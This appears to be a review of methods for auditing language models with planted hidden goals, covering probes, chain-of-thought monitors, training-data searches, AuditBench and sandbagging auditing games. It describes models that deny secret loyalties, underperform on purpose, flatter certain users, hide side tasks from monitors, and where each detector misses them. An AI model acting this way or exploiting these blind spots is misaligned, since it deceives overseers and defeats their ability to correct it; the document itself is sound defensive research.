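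But the untrained 1.5B model, which has no loyalty to anyone, gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of its 20 conversations, because it tended to go along with extreme prompts. An auditor who compared the two small models on this evidence would have suspected the wrong one.

A better comparison keeps the model the same and changes the politician. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the 7B model with four other politicians in A's place, A stood out on three of Petri's four scores. With the five simpler techniques, 18 per cent of answers revealed loyalty to A, against 4 to 8 per cent for the others. This works for confirming a suspicion, but searching this way takes many conversations. An auditor with 100 possible politicians and 50 possible triggers would have 5,000 combinations to try, or 100,000 conversations at 20 per combination.

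The narrow trigger explains much of the difficulty, since a tester who happened on the right combination would see the behaviour within a few conversations. Lamerton and Roger trained another 7B model without any refusals. Its loyalty was less selective, and it encouraged extremists who supported other politicians in up to 19 per cent of conversations, but the five techniques still found nothing at the first three levels. The samples are small, and no admissions in 150 answers is compatible with an admission rate of up to about 2 per cent.

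Other model organisms are hard to catch because their behaviour appears only with certain users or in certain languages. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained one that gives flattering feedback only if the user seems to be a researcher at Anthropic, so a tester who poses as an ordinary user will never see it. They trained another that answers maths questions badly in English and normally in any other language. Both models deny their behaviour when asked about it.

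Judges also fail on the maths model, because its wrong answers in English look like ordinary mistakes. Only someone who asks the same question in Spanish will notice that the model could have got it right. A third model from the same study invents plausible academic citations, so a judge that doesn't look them up will pass them.

A judge may also share the fault it is meant to detect. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested models developed in China on 90 politically sensitive questions, some of which the models answer with false statements. They assumed a judge developed in China would not flag these answers, and used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to label them.

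Some judges refuse to score the worst material. In the secret loyalty study, the judge that measured how often the models showed the loyalty failed to score 271 of about 34,000 turns, even after repeated attempts. Of these, 83 per cent came from conversations that met both conditions for the loyalty. An auditor who counts unscored turns as clean will therefore miss some of the turns that matter most.

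### What a probe's scores mean

Studies of probes usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a probe that detects lies, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100 per cent.

The AUROC doesn't show how many lies the probe catches at the threshold an auditor has chosen, because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that would raise far too many false alarms to be useful. The share of lies that score above the chosen threshold is called the recall, and the miss rate for single answers is 100 per cent minus the recall. One probe described below has an AUROC of 83 per cent but a recall of only 25 per cent when the threshold allows false alarms on 2 per cent of honest answers.

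Some studies instead report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the recall and the share of honest answers that the probe passes. Balanced accuracy does depend on the threshold. A probe with a recall of 5 per cent that passes 99 per cent of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 52 per cent, barely better than guessing.

### Two studies of probes on models with hidden goals

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. A model trained to call the sky green is therefore lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce the words without any belief about whether they are true.

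Whether a model organism believes it has the hidden behaviour matters for measuring miss rates. If it doesn't, its denial isn't a lie, and a probe for lying that finds nothing may be working correctly. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. AuditBench, for example, checked that each model showed its planted behaviour, but not that the model knew about it.

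Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, covering seven kinds of hidden behaviour. They wrote a prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it, then collected the model's answers and written reasoning. Another language model lightly edited these for consistency, and the team trained the model on the edited versions without the prompt. To check that a model held the hidden belief, they kept only answers whose written reasoning clearly showed it.

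They also checked whether the beliefs carried over to new tasks. In one pair of models, one secretly assumes that the user is a woman and the other that the user is a man. These models have to choose masculine or feminine endings when they translate a sentence about the user's day into French. On new tasks of this kind, the models built on the later Qwen version used the intended gender 78 per cent of the time. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94 per cent of new maths questions.

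On these models, three detectors that had worked well on lies told under instruction became much worse:

- A probe developed at Apollo Research, trained on true and false statements of fact, fell from a median balanced accuracy of 85 per cent to 52.
- A new probe called Did-You-Lie, which asks the model whether it has just lied and reads the activations at its answer, fell from 81 to 65 per cent.
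- A classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions fell from 85 to 50 per cent.

Part of the problem was the threshold. Apollo's probe had an AUROC of 75 per cent, so it usually scored lies above honest answers. But Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1 per cent of answers to everyday instructions, and at that threshold it hardly separated lies from honest denials. An auditor who used the same setting would have reported a clean result on most of these models. Cooney and colleagues also found an apparent error in how the probe's original code set the threshold. Correcting it cut the recall in the original test from at least 96 per cent to 73 per cent.

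Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI reached a more hopeful conclusion with seven of the same models. Their probes are much larger and were trained on far more data. The training set, FIBS, contains about 163,000 conversations of 28 types, half of which include a statement that the conversation itself shows to be false. Their main probe, the axial probe, is a small neural network that reads six layers of the model across the whole final exchange. Probes trained on FIBS did well at monitoring coding agents as they worked, but the tests on hidden goals are more relevant to an audit.

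In these tests the team asked each model about the goal it had and about goals that only other models had. Each model denied having any of them, so its denial of its own goal was a lie and its other denials were true. The team then removed the written reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". In one comparison, two models denied the same goal, which only one of them had. No judge could have told the two sets of denials apart by reading the text, but the probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5 per cent.

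As a baseline, the team also measured how likely the model was to answer "no" rather than "yes" to the same question. This self-report needs only the probabilities of the model's next words, not its activations. The table gives recall at a threshold that wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest denials.

| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, probe | AUROC, self-report | Recall, probe | Recall, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
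| Steers users away from harming animals | 94% | 92% | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 91% | 85% | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 91% | 86% | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 90% | 91% | 17% | 43% |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 63% | 72% | 5% | 6% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 81% | 97% | 48% | 74% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 83% | 96% | 25% | 61% |
| Promotes a cloud provider to enterprise customers | 99.7% | 99% | 94% | 89% |
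| Median | 91% | 91% | 40% | 39% |

On the typical model, the probe was no better than the self-report, which is far simpler and needs less access. But the two methods were better at catching different lies. On the model that flatters researchers, the probe had a recall of 42 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the self-report, but it did much worse on the two models that make assumptions about gender.

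It is unclear how far the two studies disagree. On the seven kinds of model common to both, Hollinsworth and colleagues found a median AUROC of 94 per cent for their probe and 75 per cent for Did-You-Lie. They attribute a good part of the gap to their probe's design, because their own simple single-layer probes reached only 74 to 86 per cent, even at the deeper layers. They have not separated the effects of other differences, such as the training data and the questions.

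In this comparison, the axial probe also had access to the model's written reasoning, which stated the hidden goal. When the team removed the reasoning and added the question about truthfulness, the probe's average AUROC fell from 95 to about 82 per cent on the two gender models but stayed at about 91 on the models adapted from AuditBench. Some of the probe's advantage over Did-You-Lie may therefore come from its access to the written reasoning.

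The newer probes are clearly better, but Cooney and colleagues' main conclusion still holds. They doubt that any current detector can support a claim such as "there is at least a 95 per cent chance that this model doesn't believe it has this goal", and think it more plausible that lie detectors can be one useful tool among several. The axial probe has a median recall of 40 per cent, so it misses 60 per cent of false denials on a typical model.

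An auditor can ask the same model many questions, so the miss rate for whole models may be lower than the miss rate for single answers. At this threshold, 100 honest denials would produce about two findings, while 100 false denials from the model that assumes its user is a man would produce about 25. The same number of false denials from the maths model would produce only about five, which is hard to tell from two.

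The thresholds are harder to reproduce in a real audit. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each model's threshold using that model's own honest denials, which they could identify because they knew each model's goal. An auditor of an unfamiliar model has to set the threshold another way, and the results for Apollo's probe show how much that can lower recall.

### When a probe finds nothing

A probe may measure the wrong thing. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two equally hostile models, one that knew it was deceiving and one that justified its hostility to itself. It reports that in layers 16 to 21 a probe for deception flagged 96 per cent of the cases from the first model, but only 21 per cent from the second and 33 per cent from an honest model. The probe relied on signs of internal conflict, and the self-justifying model had none. A government adviser that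 sincerely thought the foreign state deserved its help might pass for the same reason.

The cases in an audit may also differ from the probe's training examples. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on Google's Gemma 3 models and found AUROCs above 96 per cent on standard tests, but much worse results when the style of the text changed. Training on a variety of styles brought the AUROC back to about 98 per cent, even on styles new to the probe. Such training helps if style is the only difference, but an auditor usually doesn't know how else a real hidden goal differs from the planted ones.

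Different kinds of deception seem to need different probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) covers 2,000 probes and finds that the prompts used to produce their training examples explain 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer or training data. Picking the best single probe raised the AUROC by about 3 percentage points, while picking the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, raised it by about 11. Auditors who know which type they are looking for can get some of that gain, but a clean result from a specialised probe applies only to that type.

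A model may not hold the relevant belief in the context where auditors apply the probe. The clearest example is the model Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to promote a cloud provider. A line in its prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer or a free-tier user. The model recommended the fictional provider Bird Labs to enterprise customers in 158 of 159 answers to questions about graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, but never to free users. It denied having a hidden goal on both tiers.

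The probe caught 94 per cent of these denials on the enterprise tier but only 2 per cent on the free tier, no more than its false-alarm rate. The two prompts differed only in the line about the customer. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that on the free tier the model takes on a persona that "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the denial is sincere and the probe is right not to flag it. The audit result would still be wrong about the product, because the same model still recommends Bird Labs to paying customers. An auditor who ran behavioural tests with the free-tier prompt would also get a clean result.

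The failure on the maths model may have a similar cause. An activation oracle, which read far more of the model's activations than the probe did, also did worst on this model, catching only 6 per cent of its lies. But when the conversation already included a maths question and the model's deliberately bad answer, the probe's AUROC rose from 63 to 93 per cent. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that without such a reminder the model does not necessarily believe it has the goal.

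The evidence for this is mixed. The team kept only denials in which the model's written reasoning revealed the goal, so the model had described its own behaviour shortly before the probe found nothing. The model tended to write that it was "trained to" underperform, whereas other models wrote that they did or knew something. The team thinks this wording may have confused the probe. Both explanations support questioning the model after it has had an opportunity to misbehave.

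A probe for lying also depends on someone naming the right goal. Each question in *Telling FIBS* is about a specific goal, and the model's actual goal is always among those covered. Suppose an auditor asks the government adviser about twenty foreign states, but it is loyal to a twenty-first. Its twenty denials are all true, so even a perfect probe would flag none of them. The secret loyalty study found the same dependence in behavioural tests, where the detection rate rose above zero only once the auditor knew who the politician was.

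Finally, a model can mislead without saying anything false. Hollinsworth and colleagues built their probes to detect statements that the model believes to be untrue, and explicitly excluded misleading but true statements. If a model recommends a treaty by listing its real advantages and leaving out the costs, such a probe has nothing to detect. The auditor would have to ask the model whether its advice was balanced and hope that the probe flagged its "yes" as a lie.

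### Written reasoning

In Cooney and colleagues' tests, a language model that read the chain of thought as well as the answers reached a balanced accuracy of 82 per cent, the highest of any detector. The test favoured this method because the team had also used the chain of thought to check that the models held the hidden beliefs.

*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) describes a model organism that seems to complete side tasks without mentioning them in its reasoning, even when it isn't told to hide them. A monitor that read the reasoning did worse on this model than on the original model it came from, even when the two models wrote about the same amount. When the model was told to hide the side task, the monitor's score often fell almost to zero.

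Guan and colleagues found the leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor in a broad 2025 evaluation, cited in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026). But that paper also notes that most attempts to break chain-of-thought monitoring use explicit influences on the model. A hidden loyalty is more like an implicit influence, such as the model's own values. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that one developer's automated audits consistently find some reasoning that doesn't match what the model is doing, though the developer's more powerful models are improving.

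Reading a model's reasoning and reading its activations can give different results on the same task. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied three open models in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. When the models reasoned about security flaws in software, probes found evidence that they represented the relevant information internally. But a monitor reading the reasoning did no better than always guessing the most common answer, even when it was given the correct answer. On factual questions that included a hint from an authority, the monitor could tell which answers the hint had changed, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. An auditor therefore can't use success with one method as evidence that the other would work.

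### Searching the training data

Searching the training data doesn't depend on triggering a behaviour, because the examples that planted it are in the data either way. Lamerton and Roger recommend this search as the main defence against the loyalty they studied. They mixed their poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, randomly sampled 100 conversations from each mixture and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5.

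| Share of the data that was poisoned | Conversations with the top rating | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Every sample contained a poisoned conversation with the top rating, and one would be enough to start an investigation. But the samples would have contained about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations on average, so probably fewer than half received the top rating. This was also an easy case, since the conversations openly encouraged political violence.

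In each sample, two harmless conversations also got the top rating. At that rate of about 2 per cent, a data set of a million conversations would give the auditor about 20,000 false alarms to sort through. A small random sample avoids this but misses rare examples. If one conversation in 10,000 were poisoned, a sample of 100 would contain no poisoned conversations 99 per cent of the time. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a fixed trigger, in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

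Attackers can also disguise the data. Lamerton and Roger warn that recent methods, which pass a trait to a model through examples that look harmless, could defeat data searches completely. If nobody planted the problem and it emerged from how the developer rewarded the model during training, there may be no suspicious document to find.

The table below compares the four methods under the main conditions that cause misses. It assumes that the probe detects lying and that the auditor has the access each method needs.

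| Condition | Behavioural test | Probe | Reading the written reasoning | Searching the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test conversation sets the behaviour off | Misses | Can catch a false denial if the auditor asks about the right goal | Can catch the goal if the model mentions it when asked | Not affected |
| Nobody has thought of the goal | Misses unless a conversation sets the behaviour off by chance | Misses, because the model's denials of other goals are true | Misses unless the model mentions the goal unprompted | Can catch examples that look harmful in themselves |
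| The model denies the goal | Misses if it relies on asking | Catches some false denials | Can catch the goal if the reasoning admits it | Not affected |
| The bad output looks ordinary | Misses | Can catch known falsehoods, but misses slanted advice that is literally true | Can catch it if the reasoning gives the motive | Misses examples that look equally ordinary |
| The goal is inactive in the context tested | Misses | Misses | Probably misses | Not affected |
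| The signal is in other layers, or unlike the probe's training examples | Not affected | Misses | Not affected | Not affected |
| The reasoning leaves the goal out | Not affected | Not affected | Misses | Not affected |
| The examples behind the problem are rare, disguised or absent | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Misses |

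## Choosing a pair: what comparisons on models with planted problems show

An auditor who already has one method should add the method that finds the most problems the first one missed, which is not always the one with the lowest overall miss rate. Suppose a behavioural test misses the hidden loyalty in 20 of 100 models that have one, and the auditor can add either a probe or a search of the training data, but not both. The counts in the table are invented, and the last column assumes a 10 per cent prior probability of a hidden loyalty and no false alarms.

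| Second method | Misses among all 100 models | Misses among the 20 that the behavioural test passed | Joint miss rate | Chance of a problem after two clean results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 15 | 12 | 12% | 1.3% |
| Data search | 40 | 4 | 4% | 0.4% |

On its own, the probe is by far the better method, but it mostly catches models that the behavioural test also catches. The data search misses 36 of those models, which does no harm because the auditor already knows about them, and it finds 16 of the 20 that the behavioural test missed. The two methods should be compared by their miss rates among the models that the behavioural test has passed, which are 60 per cent for the probe and 20 per cent for the data search.

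False alarms can still change which pair to choose. If the data search also flagged half of all sound models, the auditor would catch eight more flawed models in every hundred but would have to investigate those sound models too.

### AuditBench: 13 sets of tools on 56 models

AuditBench is the broadest comparison of audit tools so far. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two separate versions, one trained on conversations and one on documents, and then trained each version against confessing in two ways, which makes 56 models. The milder training used only the rewritten answers described earlier. The harsher training, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), also used the original confessions, marked as answers to avoid. The KTO models confessed less often, and models trained on documents confessed more readily than those trained on conversations.

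In all 13 configurations, the investigator agent could give the model standing instructions, send it messages and hold long conversations with it. In 12 of them, the agent also had one extra tool. It investigated every model 16 times with each configuration, for a total of 896 investigations per configuration.

Three of the tools change how the agent gets text out of the model. The agent can use prefilling, have the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, or drop the chat format and have the model continue a piece of text. Each tool comes in a manual and an automated version. In the automated version, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, and the agent gets all the responses.

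| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that named the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Manual prefilling, user messages or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Automated user messages | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The manual tools did not raise success, while automated versions of the same techniques raised it by 16 to 23 percentage points. An audit report that names only the technique therefore omits whether the tool was manual or automated, which mattered more than the technique.

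Five of the tools worked with the model's internals: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which shows what word the model would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. Whether these tools helped depended on how the model had been trained.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average change in success from an internal reading |
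|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

The two best internal tools were activation oracles and a form of steering derived from prefilled confessions. Each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four types of model.

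Automated text completion's high average also came from one type of training. On models trained on documents, it succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs after the milder training and 82.6 per cent after KTO, probably because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour tends to generate more of them. On KTO models trained on conversations, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse. Nobody knows which of the four types a real model with a hidden problem would resemble, so Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing tools on many types of training.

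While checking the agent's transcripts, the team also found an unintended fault in some KTO models, which ended their answers by inventing the user's reply. The team corrected the mistake in the training data that caused this, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The figures here come from the corrected models.

A later check suggests that some planted behaviours are weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compares 13 AuditBench models with an untrained Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the untrained model. Only seven passed. AuditBench's main results come from Llama models rather than Qwen ones, but the check is a reason for caution about miss rates in general, because an auditor who finds nothing in a model that hardly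 misbehaves has not missed much.

None of the 13 configurations includes a trained probe, so the averages for internal readings don't show whether a probe for lying would make a good second method.

### Two behaviours that needed different tools

Averages can hide how well a tool works on one problem. Some AuditBench models express scepticism about regulating AI, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. One version of these models was trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. On that version, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and to criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared.

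The agent did even better on the same model with other tools, succeeding in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with either automated prefilling or automated text completion. An auditor who tried only the autoencoder might attribute the gain to having access to the model's activations, even though better prompting would also have produced it. The team had also used this behaviour and five others to tune its tools, so the results may be better than they would be on an unfamiliar problem.

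For the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, none of the methods that read the model's internals helped, and ordinary chat rarely worked. With automated user messages, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations. Both versions had the milder training. When the model had to write the user's side, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated researchers from different companies.

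A probe for lying could have helped at a later stage, since the FAR.AI probe caught 42 per cent of false denials on a model with this behaviour. Such a probe needs a question about the right goal, and the invented users could suggest one.

The same pattern appears in medicine-related models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that all three internal methods it tested helped an agent find a planted racial bias, but steering made an age bias harder to find.

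### When good evidence doesn't lead to a finding

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested their tools without having an agent run an investigation. They gave a tool's output to a language model and asked for ten guesses at the behaviour, or had a judge who knew the behaviour mark whether the output pointed towards it. Some tools that did well in these tests helped the agent little, and the team calls this difference the tool-to-agent gap.

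The agent never used manual text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often started the model's answer with words that the model would probably have written anyway. The automated versions may have done better largely because they generate varied prompts that the agent did not produce.

A noisy tool can also distract the agent from an approach that was working. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. Honesty steering lowered the agent's success by 11 points on document-trained models that had the milder training against confession.

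The agent also misread relevant evidence. One AuditBench model is supposed to write programs, but when a problem is impossible it writes the expected test answers into the code and presents this as a solution. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming contest problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and did not test whether the model was faking solutions. It misread black-box evidence too. After reading clear descriptions of a model that becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, it concluded that the model was a flatterer.

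A clean result from a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle can therefore mean either that the tool returned nothing relevant or that the investigator failed to recognise what it returned. The investigator here was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might get more from the same output. To judge such a result, it helps to know who or what read the output and how much time they had.

### Adding a tool is not the same as running two methods

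AuditBench measures a tool's added value, which is how much more often the same agent succeeds with the tool than without it. The agent's token budget is fixed, so using the tool leaves fewer tokens for chatting, which is why added value can be negative.

A joint miss rate comes from running two methods separately on the same models, so a poor second method can't undo the first one's findings. If a second team had used honesty steering on its own, it could not have reduced the number of problems found, although its false leads would have added false alarms. A tool that makes one agent perform worse may therefore still be a reasonable second method for a separate team.

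The averages are little help in deciding which separate methods would work best together. The agent missed the behaviour in 64.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat and in 42 per cent with automated text completion. By the limits given earlier, two separate runs, one with each method, could both miss it in anywhere from 6.5 to 42 per cent of cases. Adding ordinary chat to text completion could therefore remove most of the misses or none of them.

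### When prompting alone would have been enough

An internal reading can also look useful in a study because the prompting it was compared with was poor. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, and they trained 720 small models to remove it. Each model is built on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google and makes yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, using a hidden rule that depends on one to four of them. In one scenario, a model breaks a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is high.

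A third of the models learned to give their true reasons when asked, a third learned no reasons, and a third learned false reasons that named facts irrelevant to the rule. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and one tool's output on the same ten cases, then predicted the model's decisions in 90 other cases. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

| What the agent had besides ten decisions | True reasons | No reasons | False reasons |
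|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own reason, drawn out by prefilling | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching is an internal method that estimates how much each fact influences the decision. It improved predictions by 4 to 6 points in all three groups. Asking the models for their reasons improved predictions more than this when the reasons were true, but when they were false, asking made predictions worse than using the ten decisions alone.

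The other two internal methods in the table gave no reliable gain. Zhong and colleagues found that the methods' scores depended mostly on which facts the input contained, and hardly at all on whether those facts mattered to the decision. A tool can read a model's activations correctly and still return information the auditor could have got from the prompt.

They also proved a limit on what any internal method can add:

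gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × *I*)

Here *I* is the mutual information between the reading and the model's next decision, given the earlier decisions, the stated reason and the new case. If the reading only repeats what the agent could already work out from these, *I* is zero and so is the gain. The limit is a version of the selection rule for pairs, under which a second method is worth only what it adds to the first.

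Internal readings helped most when the agent had little other evidence. When it had three decisions to work from instead of ten, relevance patching improved accuracy by about 10 points for models that gave no reasons or false ones. An auditor who can run only a few tests may therefore gain more from an internal reading than one who can run many. The agent was predicting decisions rather than looking for a problem, so none of these percentages is a miss rate. The models were also small, and their rules were far simpler than a real hidden objective.

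### Auditing games with human teams

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a secret problem and another team, which doesn't know how the model was made, tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. Their model had learned to exploit errors in a reward model, the automated grader that scores answers during training, and to hide this. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the hidden objective. The result shows that skilled people can uncover a concealed goal, but it doesn't show which of a team's methods was responsible or which pair would have been enough. The game also had no sound models, so it could not measure false alarms.

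Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included sound models. Their game was about models that deliberately underperform in tests, which is called sandbagging. A model that hides dangerous abilities in this way might reach the public with too few safeguards. In the final round, a red team of three or four people prepared five models:

- Cedar underperformed on most tasks by imitating a much smaller model, unless its prompt began with a secret string.
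- Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, when the list of available tools had its usual layout.
- Baobab, Maple and Yew were sound, but Baobab overused double negatives and Maple sometimes switched languages, which the red team hoped would arouse suspicion.

In the first phase, a blue team of similar size had the models' weights and 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes for deception, but it could not train the models. It judged one of the five models correctly. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models, and it judged two of the five correctly.

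In the first phase the team relied mostly on prompting, trying many instructions and looking for surprising improvements in a model's results. Oak improved by 8 percentage points on the hacking exercises, which made the team rightly suspicious. Cedar improved less than some sound models did, and the team wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed.

The probe's scores were clearly higher for Cedar on many tasks, but the team was unsure what the probe was measuring and gave it little weight. Before trusting it on Oak, the team told Oak to underperform and checked whether the scores rose. They did not, so the team ignored the probe's results for Oak. Later analysis supported this decision, because the scores were no higher when Oak was underperforming than when it was not.

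So prompting and the probe had each caught the model that the other missed. If the team had held back every model with a finding against it, it would have stopped both, but only by stopping every model, including the three sound ones. Transcripts and prompting had made the team more than 90 per cent confident that each sound model was underperforming. Those figures are probably exaggerated, since a team could win only by being at least 90 per cent confident about the models that really were underperforming.

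The harmless habits also affected both methods. Baobab's behaviour looked suspicious in its transcripts, and its double negatives set off the probe. An auditor who treated the two findings as independent confirmation would have become more confident in a wrong conclusion.

The best method in the second phase was to train a model on one correct solution and see whether its scores jumped. Cedar's did, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was underperforming from 25 to 96 per cent. The team ran out of time to try this with Oak on the hacking exercises, where a later test produced a jump of about 35 points. The method can also raise false alarms, since Baobab, which had no planted problem, gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance in this way may be more practical than detecting it.

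Two underperforming models and one blue team are too few to estimate a miss rate, and both models came from the same version of Llama. The team also did much better in a trial round with simpler models. There, reading transcripts exposed one of the two underperformers, prompting raised some suspicion of the other, and the team raised no false alarms. One of the trial models had learned from examples of a model following instructions to do badly, and it sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. Cedar had learned to copy the answers of a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The probe's value as a second method depended on how natural the deliberate mistakes looked.

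### Getting models to reveal what they know

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compares behavioural and internal techniques on three families of models that use a secret but deny knowing it. One family gives hints about a secret word. Another follows an instruction hidden in the prompt in encoded form. The third answers as though it knows whether the user is a man or a woman.

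A much smaller language model acted as the auditor. It was given the type of secret to look for, the audited model's answer to one prompt, and the output of one technique. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. Some prompts were ordinary requests in which the secret mattered, and others were direct requests for the secret.

When the prompts asked about the secret directly, prefilling and having the model write the user's message worked in over 90 per cent of trials for the hidden instruction and the user's gender. Internal readings also improved on the auditor's unaided guesses for these two secrets, but by less. One explanation for the smaller gain is that a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret in its activations. Ordinary requests required the model to use the secret, and on these the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped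 in most settings.

Auditors can use this to make two methods less likely to fail together. If both methods rely on the same direct questions, both can fail when the model refuses to answer. If auditors instead apply the internal reading to ordinary requests, it may catch a secret that the model refuses to discuss.

Almost nothing worked on direct questions about the secret word, because training had strongly discouraged the model from writing that word in English. Prefilling did notably better when the team also asked for the word in another language or added random noise to the model's activations. So two techniques can succeed together even when each mostly fails alone, and comparing their separate clean results would not reveal this.

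An earlier draft of the study reported much stronger results for internal readings on the secret word. The models in that draft had trained only on examples connected with their secret, which left unusually clear traces in their activations. When Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations, the advantage of internal readings shrank. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises the same concern about auditing games in general, because it is unclear whether a tool that helps with a planted behaviour would help with one that arose naturally.

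### A newer tool tested on the same models

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several hundred models with known behaviours, then trained one small set of extra weights that makes any of these models describe its own behaviour. An auditor can add the same weights to other models built from the same base. The auditor needs access to the model's weights but reads ordinary sentences instead of activations.

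On AuditBench, the investigator agent succeeded in 59 per cent of runs with this tool, 53 per cent with the best earlier tool and 44 per cent with the best internal reading. These figures probably come from the release before the AuditBench team retrained its KTO models, so the 59 per cent should not be compared with the 58 per cent for automated text completion on the corrected models.

Results on the models from the two human games were more mixed. In answers to 100 questions, a replica of the model that exploits its reward model admitted to 16 of its 52 planted habits with the extra weights and only 2 without them, but it never stated the objective behind the habits. For Cedar and Oak, 33.0 per cent of answers mentioned some form of underperformance, compared with 15.8 per cent of answers from AuditBench models with other problems. An underperforming model is therefore only about twice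 as likely to give such an answer as a model with other problems (0.330 ÷ 0.158 ≈ 2.1), and none of the answers described what Cedar or Oak did.

The tool also often raises false alarms on models that have none of the behaviours it was trained to report. Its reports are therefore better treated as suspicions than as findings, and it would pair well with a method that can confirm or rule out a specific behaviour.

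### Which pairs to choose

These studies measured how much a tool helps an auditor, or how well each technique works alone. None measured how often two methods both miss a problem, so the choices below are also based on why each method misses problems.

| Suspected problem | Pair | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A habit that shows in ordinary answers, such as flattery | Ordinary conversations and automated prompting | The AuditBench agent found such habits reliably by chatting, so an internal reading has little left to find |
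| Different treatment of certain users | Automated user messages, then a probe for lying | The invented users can suggest whom the model favours, and the probe can test its denials |
| A loyalty with a narrow trigger | Behavioural tests and a search of the training data | The search doesn't need the trigger |
| A hidden fact or instruction | Prefilling on direct questions and an internal reading on ordinary requests | A refusal that defeats the reading may not defeat prefilling |
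| Deliberate underperformance | A deception probe and training on one correct solution | The probe reacted to a model whose answers looked natural, and training brought back the hidden ability |
| A model that gives false reasons for its decisions | Behavioural tests and relevance patching | The internal method doesn't rely on the model's explanation |

The pair for narrow loyalties differs from the one for favoured users because having a model write the user's side does not always work. Lamerton and Roger found nothing with it until they knew the politician's name, but they had only 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge. The automated tool in AuditBench can produce 100 at a time. It is unclear whether 100 would have been enough, or whether loyalties this narrow don't show up in answers to invented users.

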